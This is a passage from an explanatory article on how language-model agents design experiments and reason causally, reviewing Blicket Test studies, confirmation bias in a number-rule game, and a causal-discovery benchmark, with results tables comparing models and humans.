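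The tool-using agent had no opportunity to test whether the label mattered. An agent with that opportunity would need to choose an informative comparison, such as the same question with and without the label. Volodin and colleagues had to reward their agent for testing a causal model, but a language model can try to design experiments when asked.

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined this using the Blicket Test, which psychologists developed to study causal learning in children. In the paper's text version, a room contains a machine and either four or eight objects, some of which are "blickets". The machine turns on either when any blicket is on it (an "or" rule) or only when several blickets are on it together (an "and" rule). The model has 32 steps to put objects on the machine or take them off, and must then identify the blickets.

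A calculation shows why the choice of experiment matters. Suppose the agent knows that exactly two of four objects are blickets. There are six possible pairs and two rules, so there are 12 explanations. If a test reduces the number of possible explanations from $N_{t-1}$ to $N_t$, it provides

$$\log_2\left(\frac{N_{t-1}}{N_t}\right)$$

bits of information. Putting two objects on the machine turns it on under six explanations and leaves it off under the other six, so either result provides 1 bit. Putting one object on provides 2 bits if the machine turns on, but only 0.42 if it stays off, for an average of 0.81. Under the "and" rule, single objects never turn the machine on, so an agent that tests them one at a time keeps getting the less informative result.

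GX-Chen and colleagues found that models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, reliably identified "or" rules but struggled with "and" rules. The bias appeared across model families, sizes and prompts. Part of the problem was how the models interpreted evidence. In another test, they read a record in which object A alone and object B alone left the machine off, while A and C together turned it on. Either C is enough by itself, or the machine needs both A and C. Trying C alone would show which, but the record did not include that test. The models answered more like adults, who tend to favour the "or" rule, than like children.

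As a remedy, the researchers had the model list different explanations, discarded duplicates and gave the rest equal weight. They then told the model to choose actions that would eliminate as many explanations as possible. With enough explanations, GPT-4o explored better in the game with eight objects, and the gap between the two rules disappeared.

### Newer models and human players

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and six language models a similar game with four objects. Each model played 24 games under each rule. The table counts a game as solved if the player identified both the rule and the blickets.

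| Player | "And" games solved | "Or" games solved | Average number of tests in solved "and" games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 7.5 |
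| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 12.0 |

Under the "and" rule, GPT-5 solved 92% of its games, compared with 67% for adults overall, and used slightly fewer tests in the games it solved. The 24 games were six arrangements played four times each, with settings that minimize randomness, so they provide less independent evidence than 24 different arrangements would. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models fell short of the best human players under this rule, but no model could have beaten those players because they were defined as the ones with perfect scores.

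The bias towards "or" rules is therefore much weaker in at least one newer model, though most of the others still showed it clearly.

### Tests that can only confirm

A model can also run many experiments without challenging its current explanation. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) studied this with a number game from a 1960 psychology experiment. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6, and proposes other triples to learn whether they fit. If the player suspects the rule is "even numbers increasing by two", then 8, 10, 12 is a confirming test. It can't distinguish that rule from the broader rule "any increasing numbers", because it fits both. Testing 1, 5, 20 can, because it fits only the broader rule.

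Eleven model configurations each played 80 games of up to 45 turns. Most proposed more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that contradicted it, and those with a higher proportion of contradicting tests generally found more rules. Tests that fit a guess can still be useful, because they can disprove one that is broader than the hidden rule. Reasoning before answering also raised success rates without making the Qwen3 models choose more contradicting tests, so other factors matter too.

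Prompting the models to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Judging by the detailed results, these averages cover only the six configurations that reason before answering. The other five solved an average of 19% of games without these prompts, 25% when told to think in opposites, and 13% when asked to track a rule and its complement together.

Jhaveri and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on tests the models had proposed when prompted to think in opposites. The models then did better even without that prompt, and some of the improvement carried over to the Blicket Test.

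### Interventions on a hidden causal graph

In the Blicket Test, an agent has to work out which objects affect one machine. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) sets a harder task, in which the agent has to work out how four to seven variables affect one another. The agent first receives between 15 and 50 observations and can then intervene on individual variables, within a limited budget.

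The comparison program uses the PC algorithm to find which variables are linked and, where possible, the direction of each link. It then takes the variable with the most links of unknown direction and sets it to an unusually high value. If a linked variable's average shifts noticeably, the program treats it as an effect of the variable it set, and otherwise as a cause.

The scores below combine the share of submitted causal arrows that were right with the share of true arrows that the agent found. A perfect score is 100%.

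| Method | Observations only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Random graph | 23.6% | Not applicable |

Interventions greatly improved the program's score, partly because the program leaves many arrows undirected when it has only observations. They did not improve the language models' scores. Giving the models statistical tools didn't help either, as the models ran more calculations and intervened less often. Deb and colleagues used only eight graphs at each of six difficulty levels and one prompt design per model, and describe the results as a calibration of their benchmark. The high score for random graphs also makes small differences hard to interpret.

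These graphs include every common cause of the observed variables, which makes the task easier than many real investigations. The games for language-model agents in *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) include hidden common causes, selection bias and measurement error.

### Inherited biases and new shortcuts

Yang and colleagues also tested their model before reinforcement learning, which let them distinguish biases it already had from shortcuts it learned from the new reward. At that stage, the search cues changed its search rate on maths by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the later increase was a new shortcut. The line naming the Python interpreter already raised Python calls on Natural Questions by 3.4 points, so the model had learned that association earlier, in pretraining or instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning may strengthen an existing association more easily than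 it creates a new one.

The source of the "or" bias is less certain. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models inherited it from their training data, which is plausible because human adults have a similar bias. However, they tested finished models, some of which had also undergone reinforcement learning. Testing a model after each stage of training would show when the bias appears.

Deep reinforcement learning agents without pretraining on text have had a different difficulty with the Blicket Test. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments these agents could learn the causal structures in their training games but could not handle new ones.

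Reinforcement learning can also reward good experiments directly. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a reward based on the information a test is expected to provide, averaged over a list of possible explanations and outcomes. The reward also accounts for the next few steps, because one test can make later tests more informative. If none of the listed explanations involves a label in the prompt, the agent gets no reward for checking whether the label matters.
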